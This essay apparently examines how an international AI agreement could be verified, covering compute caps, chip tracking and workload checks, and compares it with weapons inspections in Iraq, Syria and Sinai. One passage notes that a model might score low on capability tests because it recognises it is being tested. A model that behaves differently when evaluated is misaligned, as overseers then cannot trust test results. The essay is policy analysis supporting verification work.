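# Verifying an AI agreement before the verification methods exist

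## What would an AI agreement have to check, and what cannot yet be checked?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. During training, thousands of AI chips (processors designed for this kind of calculation) run for weeks or months, processing a huge body of text and other data and adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. The finished weights are stored as a file. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference, and a single copy needs relatively few chips.

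Specialists measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of calculations it performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). An Nvidia H100, the chip that much of the literature uses as its unit, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand of them running for a month, or 2.6 million seconds, perform 10,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 2.6×10⁶, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk.

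Rival states have reason to limit such work together because they share two dangers, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*: advanced models could lower the barriers to building weapons of mass destruction, and people could lose control of highly capable systems. Because both dangers cross borders, states have a reason to agree but also a reason not to hold back alone. A state that stops by itself loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to whatever the rival's model does. Baker and colleagues observe that by 2025 lawmakers in both the United States and China seemed to be retreating from stricter domestic rules for fear of falling behind. Company heads describe a similar problem in quotes collected by the blogger tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wishes for a "slightly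 slower pace", which would take coordination, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic says he cannot slow down because of "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace".

Arms controllers deal with this problem through verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to the agreed rules. The methods for AI are young, and a deal may come before they are ready. *The Scramble: getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that an AI deal would resemble the thirteen-day Cuban Missile Crisis more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. It expects two to four weeks of bargaining, then an interim agreement that would hold activity at an agreed level for about three months while the parties work out a lasting one. This timetable is guesswork, which the essay calls a "rough sketch",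 but under any deal struck that quickly, inspectors would have to start with the tools that exist on the day it is signed.

### Four rules and the claims behind them

Most proposals draw on four kinds of rule. Verifying compliance requires knowing where the AI chips are, what the chips are computing, and what researchers and models are doing.

| Rule | Claim an inspector must confirm | What the claim depends on |
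|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | No model has taken more than the agreed number of FLOP to train | Where the chips are; what they compute |
| Halt to large training runs | No large group of chips is training a model at all | Where the chips are; what they compute |
| Limits on AI systems doing AI research | Neither people nor models are carrying out banned research, at declared sites or elsewhere | All three, but chiefly what researchers and models are doing |
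| Tests before release | The released model is the one that testers examined, and the tests could have revealed the danger | What the chips compute; what models can do |

A cap and a halt require different checks. Under a cap, a data centre may go on training, so the inspector needs to know the total compute used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier confirms that the register is correct, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. The register must be most complete at the largest sites, which matter most. If the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and the agreement lasts three months, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 3×10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so it would have to account for about two-thirds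 of its capacity. A site with 100,000 would have to account for about 97%.

Verifying a halt does not require such a total, because any large training run would be a violation. Verifiers would still have to distinguish training from inference, which the agreement would presumably allow.

The reason to limit research is that compute is only one input to AI progress. Better algorithms and data let a developer get more out of the same number of FLOP, so a fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive over time. For this reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a durable halt would have to cover research as well as chips. Scher is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff have drafted an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. A particular worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research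 that produces their own successors. *The Scramble* would place the stopping point just before it. One of Scher's example rules would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research skill.

Tests before release are the mildest of the four. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a model must be tested for how far it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and its developer may not deploy it widely until further tests show that any unmanageable risk has been dealt with. They caution that an inspector can confirm that a model scored below a given threshold, but that this does not establish whether the threshold is where the danger begins. The same caution applies to every row of the table.

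### Where the chips are

People on site can answer much of this. Each party submits a declaration of its sites and equipment. Inspectors then visit, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove any unseen. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that governments could begin such inspections immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a great deal of labour and gives no continuous view. Alternatively, a chip could send a signed report of its location (a form of attestation), which inspectors could check remotely. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the report, and present chips probably do not protect the key well enough against a state.

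New chips are easier to track because few companies control their supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that a verification body could follow each new chip from factory to data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

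Chips already sold are harder to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and the large facilities in Epoch's catalogue house only 15% of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China in general, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown parties. A verification body could probably learn more than Epoch, which worked from public records and satellite images, looked only for large sites, and had no authority to demand a list from anyone. Declarations from honest owners would quickly supply much of the missing information.

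### What the chips compute

Workload verification means determining what a chip is being used for, such as whether it is answering a student's question or training a forbidden model. Present tools mostly cannot do this, and a chip in its rack looks the same in both cases.

Measuring power use from outside the machines is the least intrusive method, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would work well against a state determined to disguise its activity. A stronger check is to re-run a sample of the jobs in the operator's register and see whether the results match. This requires a computing centre that both sides trust not to leak what passes through it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors also cannot safely ignore medium-sized sites, because several sites of, say, 5,000 chips each could together carry out one large run through distributed training.

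Baker and colleagues sort the possible verification methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that record physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues judge that the layers built on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that cheats will likely be able to get round the technical layers until substantial research and engineering has been done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made serious efforts, by installing purpose-built hardware and constructing a data centre that both sides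 have verified. This assessment is more hopeful but compatible with the first. A timeline of a few years is encouraging for a treaty but of little use to an interim agreement meant to last three months.

Very few people are working on the missing verification methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, describes AI verification as a research agenda that has only recently emerged. *The Scramble* puts the number of people thinking seriously about it at fewer than 100 full-time equivalents. According to the workshop notes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a treaty-oriented verification community is "essentially nonexistent" in China.

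The only thing an inspector can confirm today about a chip's workload is that there is none. In the worst case, where monitoring leaves doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the operator switch the hardware off and inspectors make sure that it stays off. This method is reliable, but it stops the permitted inference along with the forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart suggest a less drastic option, which is to restrict the network connections that leave each small group of chips, for example 128 of them. Text answers would still fit through the restricted connections, but the much larger flow of data required for training across groups would not. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access. A halt is therefore enforceable at declared sites even when workload verification is weak, though much permitted use would be lost. A cap is harder to enforce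 because it depends on knowing how much compute each permitted run consumed.

### What researchers and models are doing

Research leaves fewer traces than training. Scher cites an earlier study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations came from work that used less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total, which is a ten-thousandth of the 10²⁵ FLOP in the example above. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

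Two things make secret research easier to detect. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret laboratory that wanted to push the frontier would sooner or later need more compute, which is easier to notice. The relevant experts are few, perhaps tens of thousands by Scher's estimate, so a verification body could interview a good share of them. He also guesses that a legal ban would cut total frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. Interviews may become less useful if AI systems come to do most of the research. A violator would then still need chips and a capable model, but not a team of rare specialists who might talk, and copies of a model are much harder to find than people.

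Scher's catalogue lists 28 mechanisms. The ones he considers straightforward are whistleblower channels, interviews, traditional intelligence work, and signed statements in which several employees vouch that no banned research is under way. He concedes that the signed statements would not stop a competent adversary. At declared companies, he would most like to have automated reviews of code and of what users ask models to do. Companies already have some form of these reviews, but they cannot yet prove to an outsider that the right review ran every time on all the relevant chips.

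Claims about models themselves are also hard to check. To confirm that a developer released the same model that the testers saw, inspectors could compare the weights inside a protected part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart expected early versions of this soon, though perhaps not versions secure enough to resist a major state. Even if the weights match perfectly, a test shows only what the model did under that test. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers asked in the wrong way, or that the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. Scher concludes that nobody can currently put an upper bound on a model's capabilities, and so a rule of the form "no model able to do X" cannot be firmly checked.

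### Openness and secrecy

Much of this is harder to check because inspectors cannot look at everything. What they would see is often what the host most wants to protect. An inspector can count missiles without acquiring one, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the model and whatever lead it represents. Training data and code are nearly as sensitive, and a list of data centres with their power supplies would interest a military planner. Testers also have secrets to protect, since a developer who saw the test questions in advance could prepare the model for them.

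According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal scheme would let one party confirm that another is following the rules without exposing either's most important secrets. Arms inspectors approach this ideal through managed access, which means inspecting under rules that hide anything irrelevant to the question being checked. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* applies the same idea to AI by having the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders may check, while withholding weights, customer data, test sets and unrelated infrastructure details. This selective access usually depends on trusted equipment, but neither side has reason to trust a device the other supplied.

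Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often substitute for missing technology, and their main example is physical inspection of data centres. A government that wants an early deal therefore has to accept either more intrusion than it would under a mature system or less certainty. *The Scramble* assumes that frightened governments would put up with invasive, improvised checks for a few months, and perhaps they would. But the same access could be abused. Scher warns, as do Baker and colleagues, that verification without safeguards could serve espionage or political repression.

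### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

One photograph proves that an undeclared data centre exists, but to show that there are none, an inspector has to search every place where one could be. The inspector's confidence that there are none can never exceed the coverage of the search.

All four rules contain a claim of this sort. The operator of a known site must show that no chip-hours went to a forbidden run, a developer must show that its model lacks some ability, and a state must show that it has no hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden chips is the first check to fail as violations require less compute. Satellites reliably identify facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, there are many more buildings of that size to rule out,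 and fewer people work there who might reveal what the site is.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, which is near the limit of what satellites can detect, can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If all frontier chips are treated as H100s, that cluster is about one two-thousandth of the world's stock, so a census that was 99.9% complete could still miss two clusters of this size. Keeping the agreement short reduces the risk from smaller clusters somewhat, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need ten months to reach the same total and could not do so during a three-month agreement. It does not help with research that needs only eight chips.

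Koopmanschap and Barten add that if the parties track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. This helps a permanent treaty, but an interim agreement would be short, and its inspectors would have to do the full search when they are least prepared. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation a state's unwillingness to cooperate may count as a sign of violation, and an AI agreement could make obstruction a breach in its own right, so that inspectors could report a problem without first finding the hidden chips.

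### The talks between the United States and China in December 2026

No agreement that would need this kind of checking exists yet. The U.S. and Chinese governments have a dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both official texts from late September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both texts provide for a channel to communicate about AI incidents and for a further exchange in or by November.

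On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That comes closest to one of the four rules, though exchanging methods does not commit either side to using them. Six days later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as forthcoming and noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Experts interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the American broadcaster VOA, expected a notification system, not comprehensive governance. One of them, Paul Triolo, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.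 Such a channel carries what a government decides to disclose and gives the other side no way to check it.

The presidents then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's account includes keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, and neither rules nor a way of checking them have appeared. It is unclear whether approving a whole operation would count as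 involvement, or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike. Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024.

The signals about anything stricter are mixed. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, says that Trump described both leaders as wanting regulations, but VOA reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" the same week. That week the United States also tightened its limits on Chinese access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The newest step is a domestic arrangement to which China is not a party. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House and the American companies that signed its AI accord set dates for outside audits.

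## How were inspectors sent into Iraq and Syria within weeks?

International inspectors have had to start in a hurry before, in Iraq and Syria. Both times they oversaw the destruction of most of what the government had declared, but they could not establish that it had declared everything. In Syria they were still finding hidden munitions in 2026, more than twelve years after they first arrived.

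Four bodies carried out the inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear material is not used in weapons, formed an Action Team for Iraq's nuclear programme. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles from 1991, and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced it at the end of 1999. In Syria the UN worked with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the permanent inspectorate for the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

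| Body | Decision that sent it | First inspectors at work | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Action Team, Iraq | 3 April 1991 | Mid-May, after about six weeks | An agency with nuclear inspectors |
| UNSCOM, Iraq | 3 April 1991 | 9 June, after 67 days | Nothing |
| UNMOVIC, Iraq | 8 November 2002 | 27 November, after 19 days | Nearly three years of planning and training |
| OPCW-UN team, Syria | 27 September 2013 | 1 October, after 4 days | An inspectorate in operation since 1997 |

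Better-prepared bodies started sooner. UNSCOM's first missile inspection did not take place until 30 June, 88 days after it received its mandate. That is about as long as the entire hypothetical interim AI agreement in *The Scramble* would last.

### Iraq in 1991

UN Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq had to give up its weapons of mass destruction and its ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, accept long-term monitoring, and declare within 15 days what it had and where. Iraq accepted these terms three days after the resolution was adopted.

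UNSCOM began as 21 commissioners under a Swedish diplomat, Rolf Ekéus. It borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, often for a single mission, along with German helicopters and an American U-2 spy plane. Teams gathered at a field office in Bahrain before flying into Iraq. The permanent staff stayed small. In December 1993, the UN counted 35 people in New York, 23 in Bahrain and 77 in Baghdad. Funding was a constant worry. The UN reported in 1994 that voluntary contributions and frozen Iraqi assets were paying for the work, and it urgently asked governments for more cash.

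Some of the delay before the first inspections had a legal cause. The letters that set out the inspectors' rights and immunities took effect only on 14 May, about when the first nuclear team began.

Iraq met the 15-day deadline with a declaration of only a few pages. It listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles and denied having any biological weapons programme. A revised version in May added more chemical weapons. Inspectors now had places to visit but could not trust the list. The IAEA had particular reason for caution. Before the war, its inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha but missed the secret work there because they went only where Iraq had declared nuclear material.

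Iraq began obstructing the inspectors almost at once. In late June they tried to intercept vehicles carrying calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep them away. The UN Security Council (1991) demanded immediate access on 28 June and sent the heads of the IAEA and UNSCOM to Baghdad that evening. According to the UN, Iraq promised them "immediate and unimpeded access", including a right to stop moving vehicles. Inspectors later obtained the calutrons and oversaw their destruction.

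The undertaking did not last. On 6 September Iraq blocked the first team that meant to use helicopters. Later that month a nuclear team found a large store of documents on Iraq's effort to build a nuclear weapon. According to UNSCOM, Iraqi officials took some of the papers back, and the inspectors refused to give up a second set. Iraq then held the team of 44 in a Baghdad car park for four days, until the Security Council backed the inspectors and the threat of renewed force persuaded the government to let them leave with the documents. The papers contained evidence of weapon design work that Iraq had denied and that a count of declared equipment would not have revealed.

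Governments also shared intelligence, without which UNSCOM would have had few undeclared sites to search. This help later damaged UNSCOM, when American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi communications. An AI verification body with staff on loan from the American and Chinese governments would face the same suspicion from the start, and with more reason, because its inspectors would work near files worth stealing.

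### Destruction, lost records and cameras

Destroying Iraq's chemical weapons took much longer than getting inspectors into the country. According to *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed*, about 100 experts from 23 countries took part in a two-year operation that ended in June 1994. They oversaw the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of chemical agents and over 28,000 munitions. The operation covered only the weapons that Iraq had declared.

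In March 1992 Iraq disclosed that it had kept back other missiles and chemical weapons and had secretly destroyed most of them the summer before. UNSCOM could no longer count these items, so it had to work out a "material balance" for each type of weapon:

unaccounted for = made + imported − used − demonstrably destroyed

When records are poor, every term on the right side of the equation is uncertain, so a remainder may come from hidden weapons or just bad bookkeeping. Compute accounting uses the same kind of equation and has the same weakness. A company that scrapped chips or deleted a forbidden model without witnesses might be obeying the agreement, but inspectors could never account for what was missing.

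Long-term monitoring was meant to continue after the search for weapons ended. According to UNSCOM, Iraq was still refusing to acknowledge its obligations under the monitoring plans in early 1992, and acknowledged them only in November 1993. A system was provisionally working by October 1994, three and a half years after Resolution 687. It combined cameras at sensitive factories, air samplers that picked up traces of chemicals, tags on equipment, and inspectors based in Baghdad who could arrive without notice. People still had to check the devices. UN footage from 1995 shows an inspector examining the tag on a Silkworm missile to see whether anyone had tampered with the missile to remove parts or copy its design.

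Such devices preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that declared items have not moved or changed use. They help little when inspectors do not know that an item exists or what it is for. Iraq's biological weapons are the clearest case. In August 1991 Iraq told the first biological inspection team only about research, which it called defensive. Inspectors visited al-Hakam, the main production plant, but Iraq passed it off as an animal-feed factory. UNSCOM built its case largely from the records of foreign suppliers, which showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme in July 1995, but admitted filling weapons with biological agents only in August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

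Al-Hakam is a closer parallel to a data centre than a missile is, because its fermenters could make either animal feed or anthrax. A camera can show that equipment hasn't moved, but inspectors also need purchase records, other documents and people willing to talk. According to UNSCOM, Iraq tried in 1996 to impose conditions on interviews with officials and stopped inspectors from taking missile engine remnants abroad for analysis. UNSCOM also proposed monitoring weapons staff directly, because a small programme might leave no other trace, but Iraq never accepted.

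By 1998 Iraq's declarations had grown from a few pages to about 10,000, but UNSCOM still could not verify them. It judged that even a handful of remaining missiles filled with nerve agent or dried anthrax would threaten Iraq's neighbours, and inspections could not reliably find so few. Iraq stopped cooperating that year, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes.

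### UNMOVIC and what Iraq really had

The Security Council set up UNMOVIC with inspectors who were UN employees, not officials on loan from governments as UNSCOM's had been. Under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, it used the years of waiting to train people, study UNSCOM's archive and list the questions still open. Resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November 2002, gave Iraq 30 days to make a new declaration and the inspectors 45 days to resume work, which they did in 19.

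UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it withdrew in March 2003, just before the US-led invasion. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but it determined that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, exceeded the 150-kilometre range limit, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 of the missiles. Iraq's new declaration was about 12,000 pages long but resolved few of the old questions. Blix told the Security Council in February that many banned items remained unaccounted for, but warned against concluding that they existed.

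The American and British governments concluded that the gaps in Iraq's records meant it was hiding weapons. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team with free access to the country, found no stockpiles, only scattered munitions from before 1991. In 2004 it reported that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq's records had large gaps both in 1991, when its statements were false and it was hiding weapons, and in 2002, when its denial that it held stockpiles was broadly true. Unexplained gaps are a reason to keep looking, but a government that treats them as proof of cheating can go to war because of incomplete records. In an AI agreement, the corresponding mistake would be to end a useful limit and resume racing because some chip-hours were unaccounted for.

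### Syria in 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the OPCW to avert them, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The United States and Russia agreed on a disarmament framework on 14 September. The OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council made it binding on 27 September, and an advance team reached Damascus four days later (UN, 2013).

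The team sent to Syria consisted of 19 OPCW inspectors and 14 UN staff, according to Army Technology. The inspectors were the chemical weapons experts, and the UN staff handled security, transport and contacts with the government and the opposition. To keep people out of danger, staff who did not need to be in Syria would work from a base on Cyprus, while the others flew to Beirut and drove to an office in Damascus, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*.

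Physical destruction began on 6 October. Syrian workers used cutting torches and angle grinders on warheads, bombs and mixing equipment while the inspectors watched, according to UN News' *Destruction of Syria's chemical weapons programme begun, joint UN team confirms* (2013). An OPCW official also mentioned using sledgehammers, cement and tanks. The immediate goal was "functional destruction", which meant damaging the equipment until it could no longer make chemical weapons or fill munitions. This could go ahead before anyone had decided what to do with the chemicals.

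Work in Syria moved quickly for a country at war. By 16 October the inspectors had worked at 11 sites and critical equipment was out of action at six, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Mission Update* (2013). They were using a preliminary list. Syria submitted its formal declaration only on 24 October, more than three weeks after the team arrived, according to B2's *First step in Syria's plan to dismantle chemical weapons* (2013). Syria then met the 1 November deadline for destroying its production equipment, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission. The UN (2013) described Syria's cooperation as consistent and constructive, though fighting kept the inspectors away from a few locations. In November they confirmed the state of one of these from pictures that Syrian personnel had taken with a sealed camera.

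The chemicals were harder to deal with. Syria had declared about 1,300 tonnes, and destroying them inside a war zone was too dangerous, so the plan was to take them by road to the port of Latakia and then out of the country by ship. Syria missed the 31 December deadline for removing the most dangerous substances. The first load left in early January 2014 and the last on 23 June.

No country would host the destruction of the most dangerous part of Syria's stockpile, so the United States did it at sea. It installed two mobile treatment units on a cargo ship, the Cape Ray, and in the summer of 2014 the crew neutralised about 600 tonnes of sulphur mustard and a main ingredient of sarin in the Mediterranean. The units broke down the mustard with hot water, and the sarin ingredient with water and caustic soda, into waste that plants on land could treat. More than half of the 1,300-tonne stockpile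 went to facilities in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States, although TASS, the Russian news agency, described all of it as destroyed at sea.

The use of a ship was improvised, but the US Army had begun building the treatment units early in 2013, months before the Ghouta attack, in case Syria's stockpile ever needed destroying. This early work and a long-established inspectorate account for much of the operation's speed.

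### What Syria left out

Syria's declaration was about a third larger than outsiders had assumed, as The Trench pointed out at the time, but a larger declaration than expected is only weak evidence that a government has declared everything. Chemical attacks continued, and in 2017 a joint UN-OPCW investigation found the government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun more than two years after its declared chemicals had been removed.

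The OPCW had been questioning the declaration since 2014. Its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and of all the chemicals removed in 2014. It had raised 26 issues about the declaration and settled seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 others.

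Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors to look further. From March 2025 they visited more than 20 locations, took samples and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared munitions. Syria's mission to the OPCW, cited in Arab 48's *سورية* (2026), listed 54 aerial bombs of a type used in a 2017 attack and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta in 2013, in the attack that led to the disarmament deal.

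In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to the meeting transcript in the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. The search continues, and in early November a team identified what it believes to be more equipment for producing or using such weapons.

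Russia told the Security Council in September that the OPCW's staff had politicised the matter and dragged it out for more than ten years. The discoveries in May are strong evidence against that claim. They show that the inspectors who refused to close the file were right that the declaration was incomplete, though they do not prove that all 19 open issues involved hidden weapons.

The search was slow even with a willing host. The May finds came 17 months after Assad fell. Regional insecurity forced the OPCW to withdraw its staff in March 2026, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, which the authorities could not immediately explain. Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, which take time to read, according to its minister for emergencies in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).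 The OPCW's director-general warned in October that unpaid dues, above all from the United States, might force cuts that include deployments to Syria, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

Under an AI agreement, inspectors would probably also get quick results at declared sites but spend much longer than three months searching for hidden chips. Negotiators should avoid making the first stage of a deal depend on finishing that search.

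### How far coercion explains the access

Inspectors got in largely because of threats. Iraq had lost a war, could not freely sell its oil and faced renewed attack if it refused inspections. It released the team it had held in the car park under threat of force, and it readmitted inspectors in 2002, after a four-year absence, while American troops were gathering in the region. Assad gave up his declared stockpile when air strikes seemed close.

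Coercion was much worse at producing honest declarations. Through seven years of sanctions and occasional bombing, Iraq never made a declaration that UNSCOM could verify. The promised end to sanctions was also doubtful. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that compliance on weapons alone should be enough to lift them, which gave Iraq less reason to tell the truth. Pressure on Syria weakened once its declared chemicals were gone. Russia used its veto in 2017 to end the joint investigation into who was responsible for attacks. In 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had and settle the open issues. Syria did neither and lost its voting rights the following year.

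Inspectors can gain access without coercion. In March 1993 South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, revealed that his country had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, and within weeks IAEA inspectors began inspecting the weapons programme at the government's invitation. Syria's new leaders have also opened sites that Assad kept shut, although they hoped to regain Syria's rights in the OPCW, which were restored in July 2026. Both cases make the prospects for AI look better than they are. South Africa had already abandoned its weapons, and Syria's new leaders are exposing the secrets of a fallen enemy. American and Chinese officials would be opening programmes they still valued and meant to keep.

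The Security Council could not impose an equivalent of Resolution 687 on either country, since both hold a veto, and threatening to bomb a nuclear power's data centres would be more dangerous than most violations. One side could apply economic pressure, for instance by restricting the supply of advanced chips, but the other could retaliate. Each country would therefore have to admit inspectors in exchange for having its own admitted. This arrangement could plausibly open declared data centres. It is less likely to give inspectors the powers that Iraq conceded on paper, such as immediate entry to any site and the right to stop vehicles on the road, because each government would have to grant the same powers to its rival.

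If Washington and Beijing agreed, they might still be able to press smaller states and companies to admit inspectors, much as Washington and Moscow pushed Syria into its deal. But they could not coerce each other this way. If one of them held a team of inspectors in a car park, the other could protest, expel inspectors in return or leave the agreement, and it would have to choose without knowing whether the papers the team was carrying showed a violation.

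## How were monitoring missions built from nothing in Sinai and Kosovo?

Like UNSCOM, two other monitoring missions had to be built from nothing after governments agreed to create them. In early 1976 an American team built an early-warning system in the Sinai desert between the Egyptian and Israeli armies. It ran for almost four years, by which time the two countries had made peace. In late 1998 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States, Russia and most European states, began sending unarmed verifiers to Kosovo. That mission never reached its planned size, and it left after five months, four days before NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

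### What Egypt and Israel agreed

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula since 1967, and Israel and Egypt fought there again in 1973. A first disengagement agreement in January 1974 put UN troops between their armies. The two countries signed a second, known as Sinai II, on 4 September 1975. It required Israel to withdraw from the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route across the peninsula for a large armoured force. The passes would become part of a UN-controlled buffer zone.

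Israel feared a surprise attack. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998) quotes Israel's defence minister, Shimon Peres, complaining in March 1975 that the proposed terms would give Israel six hours' warning when it needed twelve. Israel also distrusted UN observers, who had left Sinai at Egypt's request shortly before the 1967 war. It therefore asked for Americans to watch the passes, and Egypt agreed. According to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, an official American history, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger did not want the United States to take on this role but concluded there would be no agreement otherwise.

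The American mission in Sinai had to report any unauthorised movement into the passes and check that the electronic listening posts Israel and Egypt each kept in the buffer zone stayed within agreed limits on staff, vehicles and weapons. It had no power to stop anyone. A UN force of about 4,000 soldiers controlled the buffer zone, and American aircraft photographed the wider area every 7 to 10 days for both sides.

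### Preparing the Sinai mission

The warning system had to be working by 22 February 1976, when Israel was due to complete its withdrawal. Congress, wary of new commitments so soon after the Vietnam War, did not approve it until October 1975. The mission could keep no more than 200 Americans in Sinai, all civilian volunteers, and serving soldiers and intelligence officers could not help run it. Clayton McManaway, who led the early planning, told ADST, an association that records diplomats' oral histories, that his team also had to build "a small town" in the desert.

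The staffing rules excluded the government departments that knew most about sensors, so the planners hired a company. A small new office in Washington, the Sinai Support Mission, would manage the work. Its field arm, the Sinai Field Mission, would combine a few diplomats with the contractor's technicians. Surveyors spent three days at the passes in December. The planners then ran a competition for the contract in about six weeks and chose E-Systems of Dallas from six bidders. A competition for a contract of that size normally took six to eight months.

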